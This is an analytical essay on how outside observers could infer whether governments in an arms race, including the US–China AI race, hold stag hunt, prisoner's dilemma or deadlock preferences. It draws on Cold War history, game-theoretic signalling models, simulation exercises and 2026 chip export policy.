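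*Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) argues from declassified American documents that the game was deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May, but the documents indicated that the United States did not favour an agreement. An outside observer could have taken the talks for a stag hunt in which Washington did not trust the offer.

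A government in deadlock prefers a mutual race (P) to mutual restraint (R). If it also prefers a unilateral lead (T) to a mutual race, it must prefer a unilateral lead to mutual restraint. Private papers can therefore rule out a stag hunt even if nobody in them discusses what to do if the rival stops.

The argument works only if the officials were rejecting real mutual restraint. If they expected Moscow to cheat, they were turning down a treaty that might have left the United States holding back alone, which a government with stag hunt preferences would also turn down. In June 1955, for example, Eisenhower approved an interagency group's conclusion that the United States should not agree to a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests except as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards. That condition could express a sincere fear of cheating or be a polite way to refuse.

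His private decision matched his statement at a February news conference that the United States saw nothing to gain from a separate ban on thermonuclear tests. An outsider who had taken that statement at face value would have been right, at least about a ban on its own.

Deadlock is especially plausible for the stronger side. According to Evangelista, the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States and its allies at the time, so Washington had more to lose from disarmament than Moscow did. Outsiders could easily misjudge this, he adds, because Soviet supporters of arms control often had to tell critics at home that the country was strong enough to negotiate. Some Western analysts took them at their word and assumed that Soviet leaders felt confident.

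Evangelista argues more broadly that theories of cooperation go wrong when they treat a government as a single person. One such theory recommends Tit-for-Tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies its rival's last move. Another, called GRIT, recommends a series of conciliatory steps to reduce suspicion, much like Plous's Disarmament Initiatives. Evangelista doubts that individual suspicion was the main obstacle in 1955, and he faults Tit-for-Tat for ignoring domestic pressure to arm. If he is right, Soviet initiatives would have achieved little that year, because many influential officials did not want the arms race to end.

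The evidence for the Soviet side is much thinner. For the United States, Evangelista could cite memoranda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary, and records of National Security Council meetings. For the Soviet Union, his sources included Khrushchev's tape-recorded reminiscences, a Yugoslav diplomat's diary and a defector's memoirs, which other writers had challenged in part. The May proposal fits a Soviet government that preferred mutual restraint to a mutual race, but governments have that preference in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The proposal would also fit a government that expected a refusal and wanted credit for making the offer.

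Good private evidence also arrives late. In 1982, Reagan administration officials refused to declassify much of the defence secretary's memorandum of June 1955. Evangelista obtained the full text in July 1989, 34 years after its author sent it to the president. Equivalent papers on AI, released after a similar delay, would be of little use to anyone deciding now whether to trust Washington or Beijing.

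Three weeks after the National Security Council discussed disarmament on 30 June, Eisenhower presented his Open Skies proposal in Geneva. It would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats the proposal as a failed attempt at nuclear cooperation. That is compatible with Evangelista's account, since a government may want to see its rival's weapons without wanting to give up its own. The United States also had more to learn from such flights, because the Soviet Union was more secretive. A proposal for inspection alone therefore shows little about whether a government prefers mutual restraint to a lead.

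### When the rival had already stopped

The best historical evidence on how governments rank R against T would come from a government that could choose whether to hold back while its rival was doing so. The Soviet biological weapons programme seems close to such a case.

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

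If Soviet leaders believed that the Americans had stopped, they preferred a unilateral lead to mutual restraint, which rules out a stag hunt for this weapon. Signing the treaty is consistent with that preference, because joining had little downside for them without inspections and helped keep other countries from arming.

But they may not have believed it. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their sites in 1991. Leaders who shared his belief would have had reason to continue even if they had the stag hunt ranking. The episode is good evidence that a signature on a treaty without inspections can't be trusted. It is weaker evidence of a preference for leading alone, and how much weaker depends on whether a few Soviet leaders believed the Americans still had a programme.

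The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its ranking for biological weapons was something like the harmony ranking, even though it went on racing in missiles. A government's ranking can evidently differ from one weapon to the next, so its record of restraint or cheating with biological weapons is weak evidence of how it ranks AI outcomes.

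The superpowers' pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 left less room for mistaken beliefs about whether the other side was testing, because large atmospheric tests are hard to hide. CNA classes the pause as partly successful before it failed. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, after nearly three years in which the United States had not tested. That looks like a choice of T over R, but Soviet leaders might have preferred a lasting halt and expected this one to end soon. Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume, and France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960.

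### Sorting arms races by game

Single episodes might be misleading, so Downs, Rocke and Siverson drew examples from many arms races of the 19th and 20th centuries in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985). They asked whether unilateral action, tacit bargaining or formal negotiation could slow races that began from different preferences.

They worked out one side's ranking at a time and used "prisoner's dilemma" as a name for that ranking, even if the rival had a different one. A full game could therefore combine any two rankings. They left out chicken because it is unstable and therefore a poor model of a race in which both sides keep arming. In their main analysis, they assumed good information, and they treated the stag hunt as an important sub-case in a later section. Some rankings that can't produce a race when both sides are well informed can produce one when they aren't.

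They cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight races that did not end in war:

- France and England, 1840–1866
- France and Germany, 1874–1894
- England against France and Russia, 1884–1904
- Argentina and Chile, 1890–1902
- England and Germany, 1898–1912
- England and the United States, 1916–1930
- Japan and the United States, 1916–1922
- The United States and the Soviet Union, from 1946

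The list depends heavily on its dates. It ends the race between England and Germany two years before they were at war, and Japan and the United States fought in 1941. Because the list excludes races that led to war, it probably also excludes some of the governments that most wanted to dominate their rivals. It can therefore show how races ended peacefully, but not what share of all races were stag hunts.

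The evidence about preferences comes largely from published histories and from the words of politicians and officials. For example, Downs and colleagues quote the British foreign minister Lord Palmerston, who argued that an international settlement over Belgium should reassure France. He wrote that in the settlement "England voluntarily interdicts Herself" from using Belgian fortresses as points of attack. Palmerston had an obvious reason to describe British motives generously. The settlement itself is better evidence than his account, because a government that planned to use a route of attack would be less willing to give it up.

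Downs and colleagues also explain why counting weapons is a poor way to infer intentions. Suppose one side builds defences, so that its rival needs 10% more weapons to achieve any given military effect. If the rival responds by seeking 10% less effect, it buys about as many weapons as before, and if it seeks 15% less, it buys about 6.5% fewer. But if it seeks only 5% less, it buys about 4.5% more, and the first side might see the extra weapons as a sign of growing ambition even though the rival is aiming for less.

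Like any other inference from behaviour, a classification like this can be circular. If a historian decides that a country had the stag hunt ranking because it eventually agreed to stop, that agreement can't also be evidence that governments with the ranking stop. The historian has to establish the ranking from some other source, such as private papers written before the negotiations succeeded.

### What exercises about AI can show

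For AI, some evidence comes from exercises in which people play governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which participants play the United States, China and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total.

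Players did make agreements, but found them hard to reach and hard to trust. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, for example by nationalising companies. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. A player who cheats on a partner that is keeping its word prefers T to R, but one who cheats because he expects to be cheated may still want mutual restraint. An account of common patterns across the games doesn't distinguish between these motives.

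Other patterns bear more directly on the payoffs. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so players who raced for a unilateral lead often didn't get one. When one bloc was about to win, the losing bloc often used military force to stop the deployment. Both results make T less attractive than it first appears, in line with Katzke and Futerman's argument about pre-emptive attack.

The facilitators also changed their own minds about S, becoming more willing over time to accept China winning the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. In the earlier stag hunt example, a credible guarantee that raised the value of falling behind from −10 to 0 would lower the trust threshold from 92% to 67%. The government would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but would be much easier to reassure.

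These are the three lead facilitators' conclusions, which an independent party elicited in a structured exercise. They are not a count of players' choices. The designers also built the game around a race, so it can't show whether the real governments would have started one. The players also have the same problem as Plous's stand-ins. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Players from outside China would probably find it even harder to think like its leaders.

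### What a survey of AI officials would have to ask

The surveys that Roussel and colleagues used for their model of the AI race asked AI researchers and the American public how dangerous the technology is. They did not ask officials to rank the four outcomes. A survey that did so in both countries would first have to define "holding back" precisely, for example as a halt on training models above a certain size, with inspectors confirming that both sides complied. Otherwise one official might have a pause in mind and another a set of testing standards. It would then need questions like these:

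| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| If inspectors confirmed that the rival had stopped, should your country stop too? | R against T |
| Would your country be better off if both stopped or if both carried on? | R against P |
| How sure would you have to be that the rival was stopping before you advised your country to stop? | The trust threshold |
| How likely do you think the rival is to stop? | Trust |
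| How would the rival's leaders answer these questions? | Whether there could be a perceptual dilemma |
| How would your own head of government answer them? | The gap between the official and the government |

The question about the trust threshold is especially useful because it helps us tell whether an official favors racing because of his ranking or because he distrusts the rival. An official who says he would race even if he were certain the rival would stop has the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock ranking, and the question about R and P tells those two apart. An official who says he would stop if he were at least 80% sure the rival would too has the stag hunt ranking. If he thinks the rival is only 30% likely to stop, he will recommend racing because that is below his threshold.

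Officials might still give flattering answers, or refuse to discuss the subject. Survey researchers have a partial remedy called randomised response. Each official is asked whether his country should carry on even if the rival has verifiably stopped, and tosses a coin in private. He says yes if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. An official who says yes hasn't admitted anything, because his answer could have come from the coin. If 70 out of 100 officials say yes, about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other 20 came from the 50 or so who answered honestly, so roughly 40% of the officials would carry on.

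This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 officials, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, nearly twice that of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The margin would be even wider if the survey covered only the officials who know most about a government's AI strategy, since there may be only a few dozen of them.

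## Which observations would tell the two games apart?

Until someone surveys the officials, outsiders have to rely on what governments do, and most of that fits both games. But a government playing a stag hunt and one playing a prisoner's dilemma react differently when they become more confident that the rival will hold back. The best observations therefore come just after an event that changes trust between the governments but not the payoffs.

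If p is again the probability that the rival holds back, the expected gain from racing is

(1 − p)(P − S) − p(R − T).

As p approaches one, this gain approaches T − R, which is negative for a stag hunt government and positive for a prisoner's dilemma government.

Suppose two governments each think their rival is 50% likely to hold back. One has the stag hunt ranking, with R − T = 1 and P − S = 2. The other has the prisoner's dilemma ranking, with T − R = 0.5 and P − S = 0.5. Each expects to gain 0.5 by racing, so they look equally keen to race. If inspectors then raise that probability to 90%, the stag hunt government would expect to lose 0.7 by racing, so it stops. The prisoner's dilemma government still expects to gain 0.5, so it keeps racing.

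A deadlock government would also carry on, so an observer can tell it from a prisoner's dilemma government only by seeing how it responds to an agreement that would bind both sides.

Few events change only trust. Better satellites and a defector with reliable documents come close. An economic crisis in the rival country makes the rival more likely to stop, but it also makes a lead easier to win, so T rises as well. A government that slows down after a serious AI accident may have changed its ranking rather than revealed it.

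### Could statistics recover the payoffs?

Political scientists sometimes estimate states' preferences from many past disputes. Lewis and Schultz (2003), in *Revealing Preferences*, based a method for doing this on a game of crisis bargaining. In a typical game, one state decides whether to make a demand, the other decides whether to resist, and if it does, the first fights or backs down. Neither knows exactly how much the other would give up to avoid a war. The researcher works out how often each ending should occur under different payoffs, then looks for the payoffs that best fit the crises on record.

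Lewis and Schultz found that a researcher generally needs several extra assumptions, called identifying restrictions, to infer the payoffs from the record. For example, the two governments that each gain 0.5 by racing make the same choice despite having different payoffs, so a researcher can't tell them apart by that choice. One useful assumption would be that the quality of satellite surveillance affects trust but not payoffs. The researcher could then compare races under good and poor surveillance and attribute any difference in restraint to trust.

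There is only one AI race, and it involves two governments. Even if each case revealed a government's ranking perfectly, a researcher would need about 96 independent cases to estimate the share of stag hunt governments to within 10 percentage points. Ten years of American and Chinese policy provide fewer than 20 independent cases, because each year's decision depends heavily on the last. Older arms races would add cases, but only if governments rank AI outcomes the way they ranked the outcomes of battleship or missile races. Researchers therefore have to rely on the few situations in which the two games' rankings lead to different conduct.

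### When the rival has stopped

The most direct test is whether a government stops once it knows that its rival has stopped, as only a stag hunt government would.

A similar but weaker test is possible when a rival cannot compete. Suppose a government is sure that its rival will lack the chips for advanced AI for five years. The government can pause without falling behind, so if it keeps racing, it seems to prefer leading alone. The test is weaker because the rival hasn't chosen to hold back and may start again as soon as it can. A government with stag hunt preferences could reasonably use the five years to prepare for that, or keep going because it worries about a third country.

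Restraint also helps tell the two games apart only if the government was free to race. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state may cooperate only because stronger states constrain it, so its current conduct is weak evidence of what it will do with more power. If the weaker side in an AI race holds back for fear of losing access to foreign chips, an observer learns mainly that it fears losing them. The same restraint from the stronger side would be better evidence of how it ranks the outcomes.

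*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* identifies a related problem. The more consistently a state repays cooperation and defection in kind, the less its rival's cooperation reveals about the rival's intentions. A less reciprocal policy would reveal more but give up some cooperation in the short term. A government that promises instant retaliation for any breach may therefore get the restraint it wants without learning why its rival is holding back.

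### When cheating would go unseen

A rival can retaliate only if it detects cheating, so another test is whether a government keeps an agreement when it thinks it wouldn't be caught breaking it. A government with stag hunt preferences complies as long as it trusts its rival to comply, while one with prisoner's dilemma preferences cheats. A government with deadlock preferences would probably not have signed, and cheats if it did.

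In the earlier example of repeated play, a prisoner's dilemma government gained 1 by breaking a truce and then lost 1.5 on average in later rounds. If the rival notices the breach with probability q, the expected loss is 1.5q, so the government cheats when q is below two thirds and complies when q is higher. Compliance under a good inspection regime is therefore weak evidence of how a government ranks the outcomes.

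Outside observers can't see cheating that is hidden from the other government either. Evidence comes years later, from defectors or archives, and may still not settle what the cheaters believed about the other side, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme. AI makes the problem harder because a company could train a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre without its government's knowledge.

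### When the rival says yes

Governments often propose terms they expect the other side to refuse. If the rival accepts, a government with deadlock preferences will add conditions or withdraw because it never wanted the agreement, as the United States did in 1955. A government with stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences has reason to sign if it expects the agreement to hold.

One retreat does not prove deadlock. A new administration may have replaced the one that made the offer, or the rival's acceptance may have made the government suspicious. Suppose a government is 60% sure that its rival is honest. It thinks an honest rival would accept its inspection terms half the time, and a rival with a secret way around them would accept 90% of the time. When the rival accepts, the government's confidence that it is honest falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.36), or about 45%. The government may then sincerely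 want stricter terms.

Repeated retreats are stronger evidence of deadlock than a single retreat. If a stag hunt government would back away from its own terms 30% of the time and a deadlock government 90% of the time, one retreat gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of deadlock, and three independent retreats give a ratio of 27. An observer should also check whether each new condition would block a plausible way of cheating.

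### Inspectors or penalties?

If two governments in a stag hunt knew each other's rankings, they would need only inspectors, provided the inspectors reported a breach early enough for the other side to respond. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, governments would also need penalties. A government with deadlock preferences wants neither inspectors nor penalties, although it may demand very intrusive inspections as a polite way of refusing an agreement.

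A request for inspectors alone is therefore evidence of a stag hunt. A request for penalties is much weaker evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because a government with stag hunt preferences will also want them if it isn't sure of its rival's ranking. Inspectors can tell it that the rival is racing, but only a penalty can make a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences stop. The terms of the penalty may be more informative, because a government that wants penalties for its rival and an exemption for itself is asking for a unilateral lead.

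Repeated play also weakens this test. If a government in a prisoner's dilemma can punish cheating by racing again, it may ask only for inspectors, because its own retaliation serves as the penalty.

### What would a government pay to know?

The same difference shows up in how much each government would value learning its rival's move before choosing its own. In the stag hunt table (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), with even odds that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 2.5, so the government races. If it knew the rival's move first, it would match it, getting 4 when both hold back and 2 when both race. That averages 3, so the information is worth 0.5.

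In a one-round prisoner's dilemma the information is worth nothing, because the government races whatever it learns. The same is true in deadlock.

A distrustful government in a stag hunt also places little value on the information. While its trust is below the threshold, the information is worth p(R − T), where p is the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. If p is only 10%, the information is worth at most 0.1, because the government expects to learn that the rival won't hold back.

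The value of an inspection also depends on its accuracy. At even odds, an inspection that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.2 in the stag hunt table. If falling behind alone is worth −10 instead of 0, the same inspection is worth nothing, because the government has to be more than 92% sure before it will hold back and a favourable report makes it only 80% sure. A stag hunt government that strongly fears falling behind might therefore reject a mediocre inspection scheme that a less fearful one would welcome. Outsiders could take the refusal for bad faith.

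Governments also gather intelligence for many other reasons. A government that will race in any case still wants to know how fast its rival is moving, how the rival's systems work and where its data centres are. Total spending on intelligence is therefore almost no help in telling the two games apart. Spending on methods that reveal only whether the rival has stopped is more informative. One such method is a tamper-proof chip counter, which gives away no technical secrets and so is of little use for spying.

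Letting the rival inspect is even better evidence of a stag hunt ranking. Suppose a government with a prisoner's dilemma ranking plans to race, and thinks the rival is 50% likely to hold back if it can't see the racing. Racing in secret then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. If the rival can see the racing and races too, the payoff is 2, so the government gains 1 by keeping inspectors out. A government with a stag hunt ranking that plans to hold back benefits from inspection, because a rival with the same ranking will hold back too. It may still refuse access to protect military or commercial secrets, so a refusal is weaker evidence than an invitation.

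Private deliberations would show the difference most clearly, especially plans for what to do if the rival stops. Officials with stag hunt preferences would discuss how to confirm the halt and when to join it. Those with prisoner's dilemma preferences would discuss how long they could continue development, and those with deadlock preferences would discuss how to reject a joint halt without being blamed. But whoever leaks such papers before the archives open chooses which ones to release, so the leaked papers may not be representative.

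### How large does a concession have to be?

A government that wants mutual restraint can reveal its ranking by sending a costly signal, an act that a government with a different ranking would not find worthwhile. Yoder explains that the signal has to hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one. However, the best-known ways to reassure a rival usually hurt both, because a state that holds back becomes easier to exploit.

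Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that such signals can reassure another state if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a version of his model in which two states play twice and the first round can matter more or less than the second. The hostile states in that version are the expansionists described earlier.

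This example uses the earlier stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma tables and gives each side a 50% chance of being a security seeker. The first round's stakes are a times the second's. A hostile state that holds back in the first round gives up a if the rival holds back and 2a if the rival races, or 1.5a on average. In return, it can exploit a security seeker it has fooled in the second round. Half the time this gets it 4 instead of 2, an average gain of 1, so it will pretend to be peaceful if a is below two thirds.

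Half the time, a security seeker that holds back gains a, and half the time it loses 2a, for an average loss of 0.5a. In return, half the time it gets mutual restraint in the second round, also worth 4 instead of 2, for an average gain of 1. It therefore holds back as long as a is below 2. When a is between two thirds and 2, security seekers hold back and hostile states don't, so the first move reveals a state's ranking.

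The range depends on trust and on the payoff for falling behind alone:

| Chance that the rival is a security seeker | First-round stakes that reveal the ranking if S = 0 | If S = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% to 29% of the second round's | 4.1% to 4.3% |
| 33% | 40% to 67% | 8.0% to 8.7% |
| 50% | 67% to 200% | 15% to 18% |

In theory, however little the two sides trust each other, there is always a concession small enough that security seekers dare to make it but large enough that hostile states won't. But when falling behind would be a disaster, the range of such concessions is so narrow that a government could hardly aim for it.

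Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose policies Kydd discusses, had more freedom to act. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West. Such a cut would have hampered a state that planned to invade Western Europe, but a state that mainly wanted security could accept it because it still had nuclear weapons.

### What happened in the laboratory

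Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. The researchers gave each player one of the two rankings and told the players how likely a partner was to be a security seeker. They varied the first-round stakes from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round.

Security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If half the players were security seekers, a cooperative move had a likelihood ratio of less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and nearly 6 at the highest. Larger concessions were more informative, but security seekers made them less often than smaller ones.

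Pairs of security seekers did much worse than the theory predicts. Averaged over all levels of trust, they cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at best. With high trust and the most favourable stakes, they cooperated 54% of the time. Yoder and Haynes attribute much of this to needless pessimism. When security seekers could have expected to gain by cooperating in the first round, they still defected 43.4% of the time. After seeing their partner cooperate, those who had defected guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated.

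So the lack of a peace gesture is only modest evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. If a security seeker fails to make one 43.4% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.434, or about 2.3, even if a hostile government never makes one. Experienced officials might do better than students, but they also have far more to lose.

### Why an aggressive government might pay more

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more pessimistic about signals of this kind. They consider the possibility that AI might give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way against any rival indefinitely. They doubt that this is likely, but a rival might attack first if it feared this outcome. They therefore look for ways the United States could show that it would never use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.

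Their "restraint" is different from mutual restraint (R). A government could promise not to threaten its rivals and still prefer to lead alone. If the rivals believed the promise, they would be less afraid of falling behind, but they would not have learned whether the government ranks R above T.

The signalling model is still useful. In it, one state is either restrained or aggressive, and only that state knows which. It can send a signal before its rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the first state gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose each side would lose 4 in a war, and exploiting the advantage is worth 10 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one.

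Spending money up front doesn't show that a state is restrained. A restrained state would pay up to 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 14, because it would avoid the war and also get the 10. So it can copy any payment a restrained state would make. Costs that the state will pay later whatever it does fail for the same reason.

A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise works better. If the penalty is 3, an aggressive state makes the promise, waits, breaks it and keeps 7. If the penalty is 12, both kinds of state make the promise and keep it, so the rival is safe but still can't tell which kind it faces. In this model, the two kinds choose differently only if the penalty is at least 14 and an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

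Patell and Guest add that a state's type may change, for example after an election. If the rival would lose 40 by being exploited, it refrains from attacking only while it thinks the chance of such a change is 10% or less.

In Kydd's game, signals can reveal a hostile state because a hostile state that holds back gives up an immediate chance to exploit its rival. Patell and Guest's model mostly lacks such signals because there is nothing to exploit until the advantage arrives, so an aggressive state can wait. AI competition could resemble either. If leaders think that today's race matters only a tenth as much as the later race to superintelligence, even a complete halt today has first-round stakes of 10%. At even odds, that is too small to reveal a ranking whether S is 0 or −10, and a government that wanted to lead later could willingly agree to the halt.

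### Which AI measures would be costly and safe?

A useful signal must be a greater sacrifice for a government that wants to lead alone than for one that wants mutual restraint, and it must not leave the second government helpless if its rival races. It must also go beyond what the government would have done anyway. Patell and Guest make this point about research on getting AI systems to follow their developers' written rules. Companies and governments already want that research for their own purposes, so funding it does little to reassure anyone.

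Some of their proposals are safe, but a government that preferred a lead to mutual restraint could accept them too, because they concern how it would use a lead. Washington could have American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for their models, though somebody could later remove it. It could also give Congress more control over the use of force, which would constrain a president without slowing AI development. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week, so it might not cover an AI-enabled first strike that involved no troops and was over in a day.

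A deposit of chips comes closer to testing how a government ranks R against T. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Deposits could also support an agreement to halt the training of larger models, with each side losing its deposit if inspectors caught it cheating.

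The size of the deposit would determine what an observer could learn. If a government that cheated would certainly lose a deposit worth 0.5, a prisoner's dilemma government with the earlier payoffs would still cheat, while a stag hunt government that trusted its rival would comply. If the deposit were worth 1.5, like the penalty in the earlier example, both would comply. The larger deposit is much better for keeping the peace, but compliance would no longer show which ranking a government had. The deposit could also become less valuable to its owner if AI made the owner vastly richer, or strong enough to take the chips back by force.

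A short, inspected halt at some of the largest data centres fits Kydd's argument best. A government that wanted a unilateral lead would lose part of its progress, while one that wanted mutual restraint could restart if the rival didn't follow. Other limits on AI may be harder to interpret. Yoder notes that it is often unclear which issue motivates a cooperative act. A government might restrict AI companies because it fears losing power at home.

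Patell and Guest's more ambitious ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Chips that block particular uses of AI could take several years to develop. To believe that a country had given up a dangerous capability, a rival would also need to know that the country had no secret systems. That might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country.

### Ranking the tests

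The percentages in the table below are rough judgements of how often a government with each ranking would do what is described, given the opportunity. The ratio compares the percentage for the stag hunt with the percentage for the prisoner's dilemma.

| What the government does | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | Ratio | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops once inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped | 60% | 10% | 5% | 6 | It may fear retaliation |
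| Decides in private that it would stop if sure of the rival | 50% | 10% | 5% | 5 | Leaks are selective and archives open late |
| Keeps an agreement when cheating would go unseen | 70% | 15% | 10% | 4.7 | It may expect exposure later |
| Makes a concession of the right size first | 20% | 5% | 2% | 4 | It may be waiting for a bigger prize |
| Asks for inspectors alone, on both sides | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2 | It may plan to punish cheating itself |
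| Pays for checks that show only whether the rival has stopped | 40% | 25% | 15% | 1.6 | It may want to time its own race |
| Signs when the rival accepts its terms | 80% | 65% | 15% | 1.2 | Its leaders may have changed since the offer |

The order is more reliable than the numbers. Signing comes last because both stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma governments would sign. But it is the best of these tests for telling a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock, with a ratio of 4.3.

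For most of the tests, a failure is less informative than a success. If a government stops after its rival has verifiably stopped, the probability of a stag hunt rises from 50% to 86%. If it keeps racing, the probability of a prisoner's dilemma rises only to 69%, because a government in a stag hunt might also keep racing if it distrusted the inspectors or feared a third country.

An observer can multiply the ratios only when the observations are independent. If a government asked for inspectors alone and also paid for checks on whether the rival had stopped, multiplying the ratios would give 3.2 and raise the probability of a stag hunt from 50% to 76%. But a government that wants inspectors will usually pay for the equipment they need, so the second observation adds little, and the right figure is probably closer to the 67% based on the first observation alone.

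## What does the US and Chinese record show so far?

The most informative tests have not yet happened for AI. Neither the United States nor China has verifiably stopped developing advanced systems, so nobody has seen how the other would respond, and the two governments have no agreement on development that either could keep or break. The record up to December 2026 consists mainly of export controls, investment, domestic rules and the start of a dialogue. Most of it is consistent with all three of the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, though not always equally so.

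### Selling some chips and withholding others

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By November 2026, the best one Chinese companies could buy was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China, and that data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route with a rule that applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to The National Law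 Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, while leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

These controls are weak evidence of how Washington ranks mutual restraint (R) against a unilateral lead (T). A government with either the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma ranking prefers a lead to a mutual race, so it would like to slow a rival it expects to keep racing. A stag hunt government might hesitate a little more, because controls also damage trust. If 80% of stag hunt governments with this much power over the chip supply would use it, and 95% of prisoner's dilemma governments would, the controls raise the probability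 that Washington has the prisoner's dilemma ranking from 50% to 54%.

The timing of the November rule seems more informative. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. A government that hoped for mutual restraint could have held the rule back and offered to drop it in exchange for limits on development. Washington made no such offer in public. But domestic politics may explain the timing just as well. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal over alleged spying, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would soon scrutinize the administration's chip policy.

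The H200 sales are harder to explain, because a government that expected the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the other should sell its only serious rival nothing, whichever of the two rankings it has. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump giving one reason for selling, which is that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". On this view, selling older chips protects the American lead by slowing the growth of China's own industry. Or Washington may not think falling behind would be a disaster. In that case, a government with stag hunt preferences would need less trust before it tried some restraint, so the lack of any attempt would be slightly stronger evidence against those preferences.

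### Racing from in front

A government that is safely ahead can slow down without falling behind, so observing what it does is a weak version of the test in which the rival has stopped. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the United States was obviously ahead and "must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He also thought China was probably many years behind in making chips.

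If he is right, Washington could safely stop for a few months to see whether China followed. Suppose that, given a safe lead, 20% of governments with stag hunt preferences would try this, and 2% of those with prisoner's dilemma preferences would. The lack of an attempt would then favour the prisoner's dilemma by a likelihood ratio of 1.2. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country far ahead does best to pause even when it thinks a catastrophe would be much less bad than winning would be good. That makes the lack of a US pause more surprising if the government believed in both its lead and the danger.

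The lead may be much shorter than Bessent suggested, because chips are only one part of AI. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models soon to be about as capable and as risky as the American models that were finding security flaws experts had missed for decades. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. With a rival that close, even a short halt carries some risk of falling behind.

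Washington's main step towards restraining its own companies was an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, sets no limit on what the companies may train, and doesn't depend on China's actions. A government with any of the three rankings would want its own companies to have fewer accidents, so the accord has a likelihood ratio close to one.

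A voluntary accord bears on whether Washington is preparing for mutual restraint, because it doesn't give a US president the legal power to make American companies stop, which he or she would need to keep a bargain with China. A government that thought such a bargain likely would presumably start acquiring that power early, but one that wanted a bargain and thought it hopeless might not bother.

### Is China running the same race?

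China has also spent heavily. In May 2024 the government launched the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in January 2025 it launched a separate AI fund with 60 billion yuan. A country that cannot buy the best foreign chips would make these investments whichever of the three rankings it held.

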